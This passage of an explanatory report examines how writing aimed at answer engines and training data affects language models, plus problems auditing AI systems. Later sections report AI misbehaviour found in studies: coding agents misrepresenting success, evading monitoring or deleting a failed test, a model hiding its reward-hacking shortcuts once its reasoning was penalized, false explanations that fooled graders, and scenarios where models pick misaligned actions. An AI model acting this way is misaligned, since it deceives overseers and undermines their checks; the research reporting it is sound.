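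Trying to sound distinctively human therefore seems to have made the texts plainer and less distinct. This conclusion is tentative because the experiment had no control group, and five people editing an article in turn for any other reason might also have simplified it. The participants had little time and no way to agree on new expressions, which may have made simplification the easiest option. They also judged their own success, so the experiment doesn't show whether a real professor would have found the later versions more human.

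### Citations that are hard to check

Pages with many references can look easier to check than they are. Chu and colleagues ran an improved detector on 10,095 pages that Google Search and Gemini had retrieved for 1,000 real queries, and it flagged 8.9% as optimized for answer engines. The share was 16.4% among pages with a listed last-change date in 2026. The researchers call these figures estimates because nobody can be certain why the owner of a live page chose its wording.

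A second program then examined the 6,663 citations on the flagged pages and rated 69% of them low in verifiability, meaning the source had little editorial accountability or was hard for a reader to inspect. The share was 74% for pages that Gemini retrieved and 46% for pages from Google Search. When a company cites its own blog, the citation can get this rating even if the link works and the claim is true.

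The program checked only the pages that the detector had flagged, so these figures don't show that optimization made the citations worse. Ordinary pages on the same subjects might do no better. In a separate test, the best version of the program gave the right verifiability rating 83% of the time. Still, adding references is a standard way to optimize a page, and if most of those references lead to weak sources, readers have more links to follow but can't check the claims much more easily.

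### The missing test with readers

No published experiment appears to have had some people read a page edited for answer engines and others read the original. Researchers have instead measured how such edits affect the AI system's answer. Wu and colleagues, for example, scored their rewriting method on how prominent a page became and how useful the resulting answer was. In *From Experience to Skill* (2026), which presents another such method, human experts compared pairs of AI answers, rather than web pages, to check whether an automatic judge could be trusted.

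The evaluation standard that Wen and colleagues propose would not fill this gap. It would cover visibility, the quality of the answer, and whether each edit follows set rules. The rules would protect human readers from some losses, such as a deleted caveat, but an edit could pass every check and still leave a page that people find tedious.

Limited evidence suggests that people and machines may favour different amounts of detail. Wu and colleagues found that answer engines seem to favour comprehensive pages. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) describes an evaluation in which people compared long answers from two AI systems. They preferred one system on 13 of 17 topics, although its answers covered fewer of the points on the marking list. Its answers were shorter, averaging 805 words against 951, and easier to read on every topic. However, the preference was not reliably stronger on topics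 where the gap in readability was wider, so people may have liked something else about the answers, such as their tone or structure.

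## Writing aimed at training data and its effect on models

Some writers aim their work at future AI models rather than today's answer engines. They hope that AI companies will include it in training data, so that the models learn from it and pass it on.

The economist Tyler Cowen (2025), in *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*, gives several reasons to write for language models. He uses them at least ten times as often as Google and expects other people to do the same, so persuading the models even slightly would extend his influence. He also wants them to regard him as important. He suggests being nice to models because they learn from human writing, in which people tend to return favours, though he admits this is conjecture. His last reason is "intellectual immortality", since his descendants could ask a model what he thought. He therefore advises writers to make their work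 free to read, cover many subjects and say what upsets them and what they treasure.

According to The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, Cowen also thinks writers can leave out background when they write for models, which already know it. That would save the writer work but make the text harder for a newcomer to follow.

Cowen was drawing on Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who has written about AI for many years. In *You Should Write More Online*, Gwern argues that people who stop publishing are erasing their values and preferences from future models. He says he would pay to have his website in training corpora, and he uploads his code with detailed explanations so that models become more useful to him. He tells writers to ask whether a text would be useful for a model to learn, and whether they would still write it if they knew a model could write it four years from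 now.

Gwern Branwen's own answer is to record things that a model could not work out for itself. In the 2024 *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, he says that "the AI cannot eat ice cream for you", meaning that only he can decide which flavour he likes. He compares writing to voting on what future models will be like. He also thinks training data affects how models treat individuals. For example, he says chatbots dislike the journalist Kevin Roose because of Roose's published conversations with Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's chatbot. This is an anecdote, and nobody has shown by experiment that Roose's articles caused the behaviour.

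Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has more objections than advice. Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs* considers three aims:

- **Teaching models what the writer knows.** ChatGPT sometimes refers Alexander to his own posts, and he is happy for it to refer other people to them. But he expects models to review the evidence equally well themselves within a few years.
- **Persuading models.** AI companies train models to be neutral on sensitive subjects such as religion, and Alexander expects this to outweigh any essay. Without such training, a model that averaged everything in its corpus would give one essay almost no weight, and a superintelligent model that thought for itself would not need the essay.
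- **Helping a future AI recreate the writer.** Alexander has no practical objection to this but finds it creepy. He hates imitations of his style.

He is tempted to try to move an AI towards his values, but he doubts that he should impose his tastes on people who will live a thousand years from now. Someone who planned to train models on great works of literature and ethics once asked him to recommend books, and he could not think of one.

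In *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, the software engineer Goedecke has a more modest goal, which is to get models to repeat his ideas to other engineers. He recommends writing more and publishing it where crawlers can easily collect it, but he sees no reason to change one's style or flatter the models. He thinks an idea spreads mainly because other people discuss it. Few engineers have read Tanya Reilly's original talk on "glue work", the unrewarded coordination that a team depends on, but so many have discussed it that GPT-5 uses the term when asked about such work.

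This fits what people know about how developers build a corpus. A forum discussion, *Where should one post to get into the training data*, recommends GitHub, a site for sharing code, and notes that extra copies of a text may not help because developers remove duplicates. A hundred people who discuss an idea in their own words produce a hundred different texts, so removing duplicates would not exclude them.

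### Whether later training cancels the effect

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns from the corpus. In post-training, they teach it to follow instructions and behave as they want. Alexander objects that post-training will override whatever a writer contributed to pretraining.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained four small models on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned (contrary to what the AI's developers or users would want). In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the official goals or to the AI's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

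| Text about AI in the corpus | Scenarios the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents added in which AIs behave badly | 51% | 40% |
| Documents added in which AIs behave well | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one trained with documents about well-behaved AIs did so 9% of the time. Post-training therefore did not cancel the effect of those documents, but the model trained with documents about badly behaved AIs ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. A writer who wants to influence a model can't assume that the effect will survive later training, or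 even that it won't reverse.

The experiment also added far more text than one writer could produce. The added documents made up about 1% of the corpus, or 5.5 billion tokens, which is as much as two million essays of 2,000 words. The experiment supports Gwern's belief that writing about AI collectively affects models, but it gives an individual little reason to expect to change a model's general behaviour. An essay on a narrow subject that few others discuss is more likely to affect what a model knows about that subject.

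It is also unclear how far the result applies to larger models. A model that chooses the approved answer from two written options may still behave differently when it has a real task.

### Keeping some writing out

Some people who write about AI safety want to keep part of their work out of training data. They worry that a misaligned model could use what it learned about tests and monitoring to avoid detection. An author can ask crawlers to stay away, put a page behind a login, or add a "canary string", an unusual code that developers can search for to filter the page out of their training data. Crawler requests and canary strings work only if developers cooperate, and none of the three measures removes copies that other people have posted.

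A model that can search the web may still find a page that was kept out of its training corpus. Excluding the page could nevertheless help researchers, who could test the model without web access and watch it more closely when it opens such a page. But a model needs some of the knowledge in these pages to help with safety research.

The experiment by Tice and colleagues partly supports removing text, since the model trained with most text about AI removed chose fewer misaligned actions. But adding documents about well-behaved AIs worked much better, and doing both worked about as well as adding the documents alone. The researchers measured what models tend to do, but the worry about monitoring is what models know how to do. Detailed knowledge of safety tests might make a misaligned model more dangerous, even if it would be harmless in an aligned one.

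When many publishers withdraw their work, the mix of sources that remains can change. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examines state media in FineWeb, a large public training corpus. State media here include both independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and outlets whose governments control what they publish. In the English part of the corpus, the controlled outlets' share of state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last jump, which began in late 2024, came mainly from independent outlets blocking crawlers.

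Some of the increase depends on how the researchers classified outlets. They applied 2025 labels to every year, but with 2022 labels the share still rose from 33% to 82%. All state media made up only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025, so they would hardly affect most subjects. State media's share is much higher in languages with little other text online, such as Uyghur (17.8% of pages) and Belarusian (7.8%). In both languages, controlled outlets published more than half of the state media pages.

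### What state media do to models

Governments publish such articles mostly for people, but the articles can influence models anyway. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese part of a public training corpus for text that closely matched material the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

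To test the effect, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2, an open model, on state-coordinated articles. After training on only 6,400 articles, the new version gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when asked political questions in Chinese. If the articles had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%.

This experiment used far fewer documents than the one by Tice and colleagues, but the results don't necessarily conflict, because the two teams added their documents differently. Llama 2 was trained on the articles after its main pretraining, with no other text to dilute them. Someone who posts 6,400 articles online can't arrange that, since a developer would mix them with billions of other pages. The result shows that such articles can change a model's answers, but it doesn't show how many a propagandist would need to publish.

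Commercial models behave as one would expect if they had learned from similar material. Nine annotators who did not know which answer was which judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's government than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also gave answers more favourable to the government in the languages of countries with less press freedom. These comparisons can't establish the cause, because people who write in different languages also disagree about politics for reasons other than state control. The experiment with Llama 2 makes training on such material a more convincing explanation.

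### Propaganda aimed at models

The best-known suspected attempt to plant propaganda in models involves the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. *TildeOpen LLM*, a 2026 paper on a multilingual language model, notes that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of these sites in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at people, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

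A month later NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, found a much lower rate and little evidence of grooming. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. According to an article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. The study attributes the references to these sites to data voids.

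The dispute continued in late 2026. The Global Disinformation Index's report *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated false or contested claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers to one group of questions. But in December, Greene and Shapiro wrote in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier studies had suggested. When chatbots gave the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

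These findings can all be true because the researchers asked different questions. GDI chose subjects with almost no mainstream coverage, and its 70% applies to 128 answers per model about contested claims. Greene and Shapiro also asked general questions about Ukraine, and chatbots repeated propaganda even less often there than on the Kremlin's preferred subjects. They think earlier estimates were high mainly because those studies asked too few questions, a criticism that also applies to the 13 questions behind the 5% figure. Greene and Shapiro's result is the better guide for ordinary questions about the war, though GDI's may be closer for obscure rumours.

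The sources an AI assistant cites also depend on language. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of their Russian answers, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. A citation doesn't mean that the assistant repeated a false claim, but voters who used the assistants in Russian were getting information from different sources.

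Most of this evidence concerns what chatbots find when they search, so it shows little about whether propaganda has entered their training data. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the gap between languages mainly to retrieval. A company can quickly fix a retrieval problem by blocking a site, but blocking the site won't remove a false claim that a model learned in training.

Developers can also exclude propaganda before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) filters Russian-language text on certain subjects because Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's, so the remaining text makes official opinion look more widely shared than it is. The filter could also remove honest writing in Russian on those subjects.

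### Quality filters as ranking functions

Propaganda is a small part of the web, but search-optimized pages are common. Whether a model learns from these pages depends partly on how developers filter its training data.

A developer usually starts with a crawl of the web, extracts the main text of each page and discards pages that are too short or in the wrong language. A quality filter then removes text that doesn't look like ordinary prose. He and Govindan describe the filter for Dolma, a public training corpus. It deletes lines that don't end in punctuation, then rejects a page for any of these faults:

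- many repeated phrases or lines
- few words made of letters
- too few common English words
- too many lines that begin with bullet points or end with an ellipsis

Like a search engine's ranking function, such a filter relies on indirect signs of quality. It would reject most spam from the 1990s. A page that repeats "London hotels" fifty times would fail for repetition, and the filter would remove the lines of a keyword list because they lack punctuation. But Rover.com's unhelpful page on cats and blueberries had full sentences and ordinary words, so it would probably pass if it didn't have too many bullet points. Much of what its writers did to satisfy Google's software would also satisfy this filter.

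He and Govindan used the Dolma filter to prepare pages for their study of AI-generated sites, and their figures allow a rough check of whether pages from sites that rank well in search tend to pass it. Among English pages that were long enough, 89% of those from sites in Bing's search results passed, compared with 85% of those from recent Common Crawl archives. The difference is consistent with this but small. The researchers also collected the two groups differently, and all the searches were how-to questions, which tend to lead to pages of prose.

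Other filters rank pages more directly, by how closely they resemble examples of good text. A developer trains a program on the examples, has it score every page, and keeps the pages with the highest scores. DCLM, the corpus that Tice and colleagues used, contains roughly the top 10% of pages scored this way. The examples for its filter included popular explanations from a Reddit forum and a set of instructions and answers, much of it written by GPT-4. A filter of this kind could favour pages that answer questions in a clear, confident tone, as many pages optimized for answer engines do, whether or not the answers are right.

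However, writers mostly lack the feedback that changed writing for search engines. A website owner can see which pages Google ranks first, but developers don't announce which pages passed their filters, so most writers have no successful examples to copy. Some filters are published, though, and writers can check their text against them, much as companies could look up the 2011 list of negative words. For example, a propagandist could run Dolma's rules on an article before posting it and rewrite the parts that failed.

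Removing duplicates provides limited further protection against mass publication. FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so an article that stays online for years can count several times. Removing duplicates across the whole corpus would leave only about 58 million of the 118 million state-media articles that Li and colleagues found. A reworded copy may get through even within one crawl, and language models make rewording almost free.

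### How much of the web is AI-generated

Researchers have measured AI-generated text much more thoroughly than optimized text. In *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025), He, Govindan and Madhyastha searched Bing for 2,000 how-to questions and classified 10,232 of the sites in the results. They found that language models had written most of the text on 1,019 of them, or about 10%. In the 2026 DeGenTWeb study, He and Govindan used five times as many questions and an improved detector, and also sampled sites from Common Crawl. Visokay, Pan and colleagues published estimates based on 5.1 million pages in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (October 2026).

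| Study | What the researchers counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He and colleagues | Sites in Bing's results in 2025 with mostly AI-generated text | 10.0% |
| He and Govindan | The same, with more searches | 13.6% |
| He and Govindan | Sites in Common Crawl, January to July 2026, with mostly AI-generated text | 20.9% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in Common Crawl, August 2026, with AI-generated or AI-edited text | about 24% |

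The last two figures measure different things, although they look similar. Visokay and colleagues included AI-edited pages, whereas He and Govindan tried to exclude sites where a person wrote the text and a model polished it. A large site also counts once in a survey of sites but many times in a survey of pages.

In the 2025 study, 10.1% of sampled sites that first appeared in Common Crawl in 2024 or 2025 were mostly AI-generated, almost the same share as in Bing's results. The study suggested that search engines show people more of these sites than they would meet at random, because the share in its full Common Crawl sample was only 4.3%. But the full sample included sites archived as early as 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

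Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of web pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. They also sorted websites by PageRank, Google's early measure of links. In August 2026 the share was 11.6% on the best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least connected, which include small-business and personal sites.

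About 79% of the growth since late 2021 came from the two least-connected groups of sites, but these groups also have about 70% of all the pages, so they are only somewhat overrepresented. A developer who used only well-connected sites would get less AI-generated text, though still some, and would lose most of the web's small sites, including those that people write themselves.

Even a low rate of false alarms from a detector matters when AI-generated sites are rare. In He and Govindan's example, 5% of sites are AI-generated and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the others. About one in six flagged sites would then be a false alarm, even if the detector caught every AI-generated site. The 2025 detector wrongly flagged 1.2% of sites from before ChatGPT, so perhaps one percentage point of its 10% was an error. The 2026 version wrongly flagged only 0.12% of older sites in tests. One of those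 sites was an online Bible, probably because its text appears so often in training data that models predict it easily, as they do their own writing.

AI text that detectors miss is now the larger problem, so He and Govindan treat their figures as minimums. Visokay and colleagues combined two detectors and corrected for both kinds of error. They used pages from before 2022 to estimate false alarms, and texts of known origin to estimate how much the detectors missed. Their correction depends on those texts of known origin, which may not represent everything that recent models write.

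### Model collapse

In 2023 researchers began to warn that models would get worse if they were trained on earlier models' output. In a 2024 Nature paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text and repeated the process. Rare material disappeared first, and later models produced nonsense.

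To see why errors build up, suppose a model has to learn one number, an average, from 100 real measurements. Its estimate will be slightly wrong. If a second model learns only from 100 measurements generated by the first, its estimate will include that error plus a new one. These errors are random and partly cancel out, so after 20 generations the typical error is √20 times the original, or about 4.5 times as large.

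Now suppose that each model learns from all the measurements so far, including the real ones. The second batch is only half of the data, so it adds half as much error, the third adds a third as much, and so on. After 20 generations, the typical error is

√(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/400) ≈ 1.26

times the original one, and it never exceeds about 1.28 times, however long the process continues. This assumes that the invented measurements vary as much as the real ones.

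Experiments support this. Shumailov's team found that keeping just 10% of the original data made the decline much smaller. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained series of small language models on children's stories. The models got worse when each generation's text replaced the previous data, but not when the researchers added the new text to the old data.

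In practice, AI-generated text adds to human writing in training data more than it replaces it. Developers can keep old crawls, and Visokay and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the pages in the August 2026 crawl had no AI-generated text. People also choose which AI-generated texts to publish, and developers filter them again, so the text is not a random sample of what models produce. Developers also add such text on purpose. In *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing*, Gwern mentions his explainer "AI Cannibalism Can Be Good", on how training on AI output can bring gains. The documents that Tice and colleagues added were all AI-generated, and they lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by at most four percentage points.

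A sudden collapse therefore looks unlikely as long as developers keep plenty of human writing. But a model can avoid collapse and still learn something false from its corpus. If a thousand shops publish reworded versions of the same invented statistic, old crawls won't correct it, because they predate it.

### The missing test of optimized text

In 2024, Schneier and Donath predicted that optimized text would degrade later models, but this remains untested. No published experiment appears to have trained one model on search-optimized pages and another on comparable ordinary pages. The closest studies changed what the documents said. Tice and colleagues added stories about AI, and Waight and colleagues added political articles, so neither study shows how padding, repeated product names or question-and-answer headings affect a model.

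Almost no evidence distinguishes optimized text written by people from AI-generated text. The detectors used to measure the shares look for a language model's style, and can't show why someone published a page. Research on model collapse has the same limitation, since it compares real data with model output without accounting for whether the real data included pages that people wrote for Google.

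Writing aimed at training data could help or harm the models trained on it. Padding uses up training time on sentences that contain little information, and herding may make a common claim look better supported than it is. But clear headings and passages that name their subject might make facts easier for a model to learn.

Researchers could use old web crawls to test how search-optimized pages affect the models trained on them. People, or software much cruder than today's, wrote almost all the optimized pages published between Google's Panda update in 2011 and the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Researchers could sort pages from those years by signs of optimization, match them by subject and type of publisher, and train a small model on each group. Matching would be the hard part, because a page with no optimization may come from someone who didn't know how to build a website.

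## What it does to the auditing of AI systems

A regulator may want to know why a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, or a journalist why it recommended one bank over another. Much of their evidence is text that someone else wrote, often to suit machine readers. This affects four common audit tasks: working out what a model read before it answered, checking that a cited source supports the answer, inspecting training data, and reading the documents companies publish about their systems.

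### Reconstructing what a model read

Opening an answer engine's sources in a browser won't always show an auditor what the engine read, because a site can send programs a different text from the one it shows people. If 2% of the sources do this, an auditor who reads only the browser versions will find none of the differences, even after a million pages.

An auditor who compares both versions of randomly chosen sources has a 98% chance of finding no difference at each one. For 100 sources, the chance of finding at least one difference is therefore

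1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

or 87%. It reaches 95% with 149 sources. A clean result from 100 sources would not prove that all the engine's sources were the same for both readers, since even if nearly 3% of them differed, an auditor would get a clean result one time in twenty.

It is hard for auditors to get the version of a web page that an AI agent receives, because sites may respond differently to someone imitating the agent. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages from 4,705 popular websites as an ordinary browser and under the names of various AI agents. When they used the name of ChatGPT's page fetcher, 74% of sites sent the same page as they sent the browser, 5% sent an altered one and 21% refused. Many sites probably refused because they suspected an impostor. Anthropic's real fetcher, which uses internet addresses that the company has published,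 received 77% of a sample of pages that sites had refused to send the researchers when they used its name.

Most of the altered pages were not aimed at AI. An invented research bot received altered pages from 2.9% of sites, often just shorter or simpler versions. Only four of 4,705 sites sent agents text that was addressed to AI systems and missing from the version sent to browsers. One was a major news publisher that gave AI agents a page with a bank's sponsored copy, while people and Google's search crawler got the page without it. At that rate, an auditor who compared 100 random sites would have about an 8% chance of finding an example, and would need to compare roughly 3,500 for a 95% chance.

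Auditors also face false alarms, because headlines and advertisements change between visits. Chen and colleagues found that a simple comparison flags 7.2% of sites by chance. If two sites in a sample of 100 really differ, an auditor would also have to investigate about seven false alarms. The researchers fetched each page several times as a browser to learn how much it normally varied. This cut false alarms to 0.9% of sites and still caught 97% of the differences they planted on test pages.

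Differences between the version of a page an agent receives and the version a browser receives can substantially change the answer a person gets. Chen and colleagues had six models answer questions using the agent's version of a page and then a browser's version. When the agent's version lacked some of the text, the share of pages on which a judge model found materially different answers was 61 to 78 percentage points higher than when the models read two browser copies.

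Auditors also usually start work after someone has complained about an answer. By then the site's owner may have edited the page or removed hidden text. When Chen and colleagues checked again after four or five days, one in ten of the alterations for AI agents had disappeared. The only dependable evidence is a copy that the answer engine saved when it fetched the page, with the time, the address and the name the engine used to identify itself. The engine should also record which passages it gave the model, since the model may have received only one paragraph of a long page. Without these records, an auditor can't tell whether the page was misleading or the model misread it.

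### Checking that a source supports an answer

An auditor can check a citation by opening the page and looking for the claim. This catches citations a model has made up, but it doesn't catch planted sources. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, 28.6% of all responses used a claim from a planted page and linked to that page. All of those citations would pass the check, because the linked pages contained the claims.

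Guerra and colleagues illustrate the danger with a parent who asks whether an invented supplement, Ulvexa, is safe for a child. If the people selling it wrote every page about it, an answer could cite several sources accurately and still be an advertisement. Besides checking the citations, the auditor has to ask who wrote each source and how the writer knew.

Optimization makes those questions harder to answer, because an auditor may also have to judge any references that a page's owner added to get the page cited. Herding makes them harder still. Suppose three pages on a phone's battery life each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If the writers tested the phone independently, all three will be wrong less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If two of them copied the third, all three will be wrong 20% of the time, though an answer that cites them looks just as reliable.

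An auditor checking citations can also blame the wrong party when a site sends different text to different visitors. If the supporting sentence appeared only in the version sent to the agent, an auditor who opened the page in a browser would conclude that the model had invented it.

### Inspecting training data

An answer may come from what a model learned in training and not from any page it has just opened. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that searches for the possible origins of such answers. It works with OLMo, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, makes the training data public. The tool works in five steps:

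1. It finds the longest passages in the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the ones that are long and contain uncommon words, up to about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten training documents for each passage.
4. It merges passages that overlap, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well they match the question and answer, using the search formula BM25.

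The tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds. It is fast because its index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so the program can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found the same words in training documents. Many training documents include the address of the original web page, so the user can judge the source.

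Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer. The model might have written the same sentence without it. Some methods estimate a document's actual influence, but they require too much computation for a corpus this large.

Adapted writing makes exact matches less informative. If many sites reword the same false claim, OLMoTrace may find none of their pages, even though the model learned the claim from them collectively. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that exact counts miss a sentence even when the only change is a curly quotation mark or a moved line break, so they can only understate how often the sentence appeared in a model's training data. Stock phrases that writers have copied can instead produce too many matches. When a passage appears in more than ten places, OLMoTrace picks ten at random, which tells an auditor little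 about who wrote it first.

*Mimir* (2026) reports an audit of a small language model against its full training data of about 141 million documents. Besides asking ordinary questions, the auditors gave the model 2,000 openings from its training sources, each 50 tokens long, and checked what it wrote next for copying. They found exact matches of 50 tokens or more in only 847 documents. This is reassuring about copying, although 2,000 prompts could not have exposed everything the model had memorized. It also suggests that auditors could trace very little of a model's writing to its training documents by looking for long exact matches.

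Auditors can learn more from tracing when they look for patterns across many answers. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) presents SimpleTrace, which follows similar steps but processes answers in batches. An auditor could use such a tool to check whether a model's answers about a product repeatedly match the seller's pages.

All of this requires the training data, which developers often keep secret. The European Union requires more limited disclosure. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a general-purpose AI model has to publish a summary of the content used to train it. This is meant to make training data more transparent and to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), which evaluates some of the published summaries, explains that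 the rule began to apply on August 2, 2025.

Providers fill in a common template, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". An auditor can learn from a summary broadly where the text came from, but can't use it to search the corpus for a phrase or estimate how much of the corpus was padding or reworded press releases, because both tasks require the pages themselves.

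### Reading what companies write about their systems

Companies also write about AI in their annual reports, and government bodies have begun to support research that uses language models to read them. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026), sponsored by the UK's AI Security Institute, analysed 9,821 reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. A keyword search picked out 24,189 passages. Gemini 3 Flash then recorded whether each one described a use of AI, a risk from it, a supplier or an actual case of harm, and rated how specific the disclosures were.

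The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports contained AI risk disclosures that the researchers classed as substantive, meaning they explained a specific mechanism and gave concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. One example of a substantive passage describes spending £5 million to bring three AI systems into line with EU law. A generic one might say only that AI is developing quickly and could affect the business. An auditor who counted mentions of risk would have overestimated how much more open companies had become.

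Companies could also learn to satisfy the stricter measure. Jaworski and Sutton published their code and the exact instructions they gave the model, which lets other researchers check and repeat their work. A company can use the same instructions to rate a draft report and add figures until the rating improves, much as companies seem to have adapted to the 2011 list of negative words. Nothing in the study suggests that any company has done this. The researchers write that "disclosure is not exposure". The model rates only the text, so its rating doesn't show whether a company spent the £5 million.

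Some published criteria are harder to satisfy with words alone. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores AI companies on what they disclose, gives a point for naming the company's web crawler and explaining how site owners can opt out. A company that writes its answer to win this point still gives the public useful information, which site owners can check against their server records. A company could much more easily use good prose to win a point for having a "robust" safety process.

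### How a measure fails once writers know it

An invented example shows how a measure can lose its value. Of 100 companies, 20 have serious problems with their AI systems. An auditor's program flags any company whose report uses many hesitant words, such as "possibly". At first it flags 15 of the 20 companies with problems and 8 of the other 80. Then the rule becomes known, and 10 of the 15 flagged companies with problems edit out the hesitant words.

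| | Before the rule is known | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports flagged | 23 | 13 |
| Flagged reports from companies with problems | 15 of 23 (65%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |
| Unflagged reports from companies with problems | 5 of 77 (6%) | 15 of 87 (17%) |

The same 20 companies still have problems, even though the number of flagged reports has fallen by almost half. A company that passes the test is now nearly three times as likely as before to have problems.

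Google described a similar effect in a model's written reasoning in October 2026. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating, such as code that passes a test without solving the problem. In one small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the reasoning as well as to the solutions. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often the model used words related to cheating, fell by 61%. But signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

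In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model's use of these words stayed about the same throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any released model. At the end of that run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so reading its reasoning would have caught many of them. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google avoids penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning.

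This result concerns a model's text, so it is only a partial guide to how companies behave. A company's lawyers can look up a list of words and decide to avoid them, but the model had no list and may not have intended to hide anything, since training could have made the penalized wording less likely. A model's reasoning can also help produce its answer, whereas an annual report describes past events.

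The comparison holds where the pressure to change the wording is stronger than the pressure to change the behaviour it describes. Google's evidence on this point is more direct than that of Cao and colleagues, who showed that companies changed their wording but not whether they behaved any differently. Google could examine the model's solutions as well as its reasoning, and saw the reasoning text improve while the cheating increased.

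### How machines help auditors

Software lets auditors check far more text than they could read themselves. At two hours a report, one person would need about ten years to read the reports in the UK study. Structured disclosures can save even more work. With XBRL labels, for example, a program can compare the same figure across thousands of companies, and a common template similarly makes training-data summaries easier to compare.

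AI reviewers are especially useful for finding rare problems. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote code. In about 2% of them, an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and about 2% included severe attempts to evade monitoring. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set. If a problem occurs in 2% of sessions, someone who reads 20 at random has a 67% chance of finding no case of it.

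An automatic reviewer can also be harder to fool than a person in a hurry. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes attempts at coding tasks by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that automatic graders had marked as cheating. When peralice skimmed the attempts, the model's explanations were so convincing that the graders seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that the numbers in the explanations differed from those in the code, and that the model had misrepresented what it did.

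But AI reviewers make many mistakes. Jaworski and Sutton compared Gemini's labels with a person's on 474 passages. Gemini found 97% of the passages about AI risk, and 82% of its risk labels were correct. For passages about companies using AI, only 57% of its labels were correct. In the full set of reports, it labelled nine passages as describing actual harm from AI. The researchers read all nine and agreed with five of the labels. A few false alarms are easy to correct, but nobody rereads the passages that a reviewer misses.

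### Remedies and what they cost

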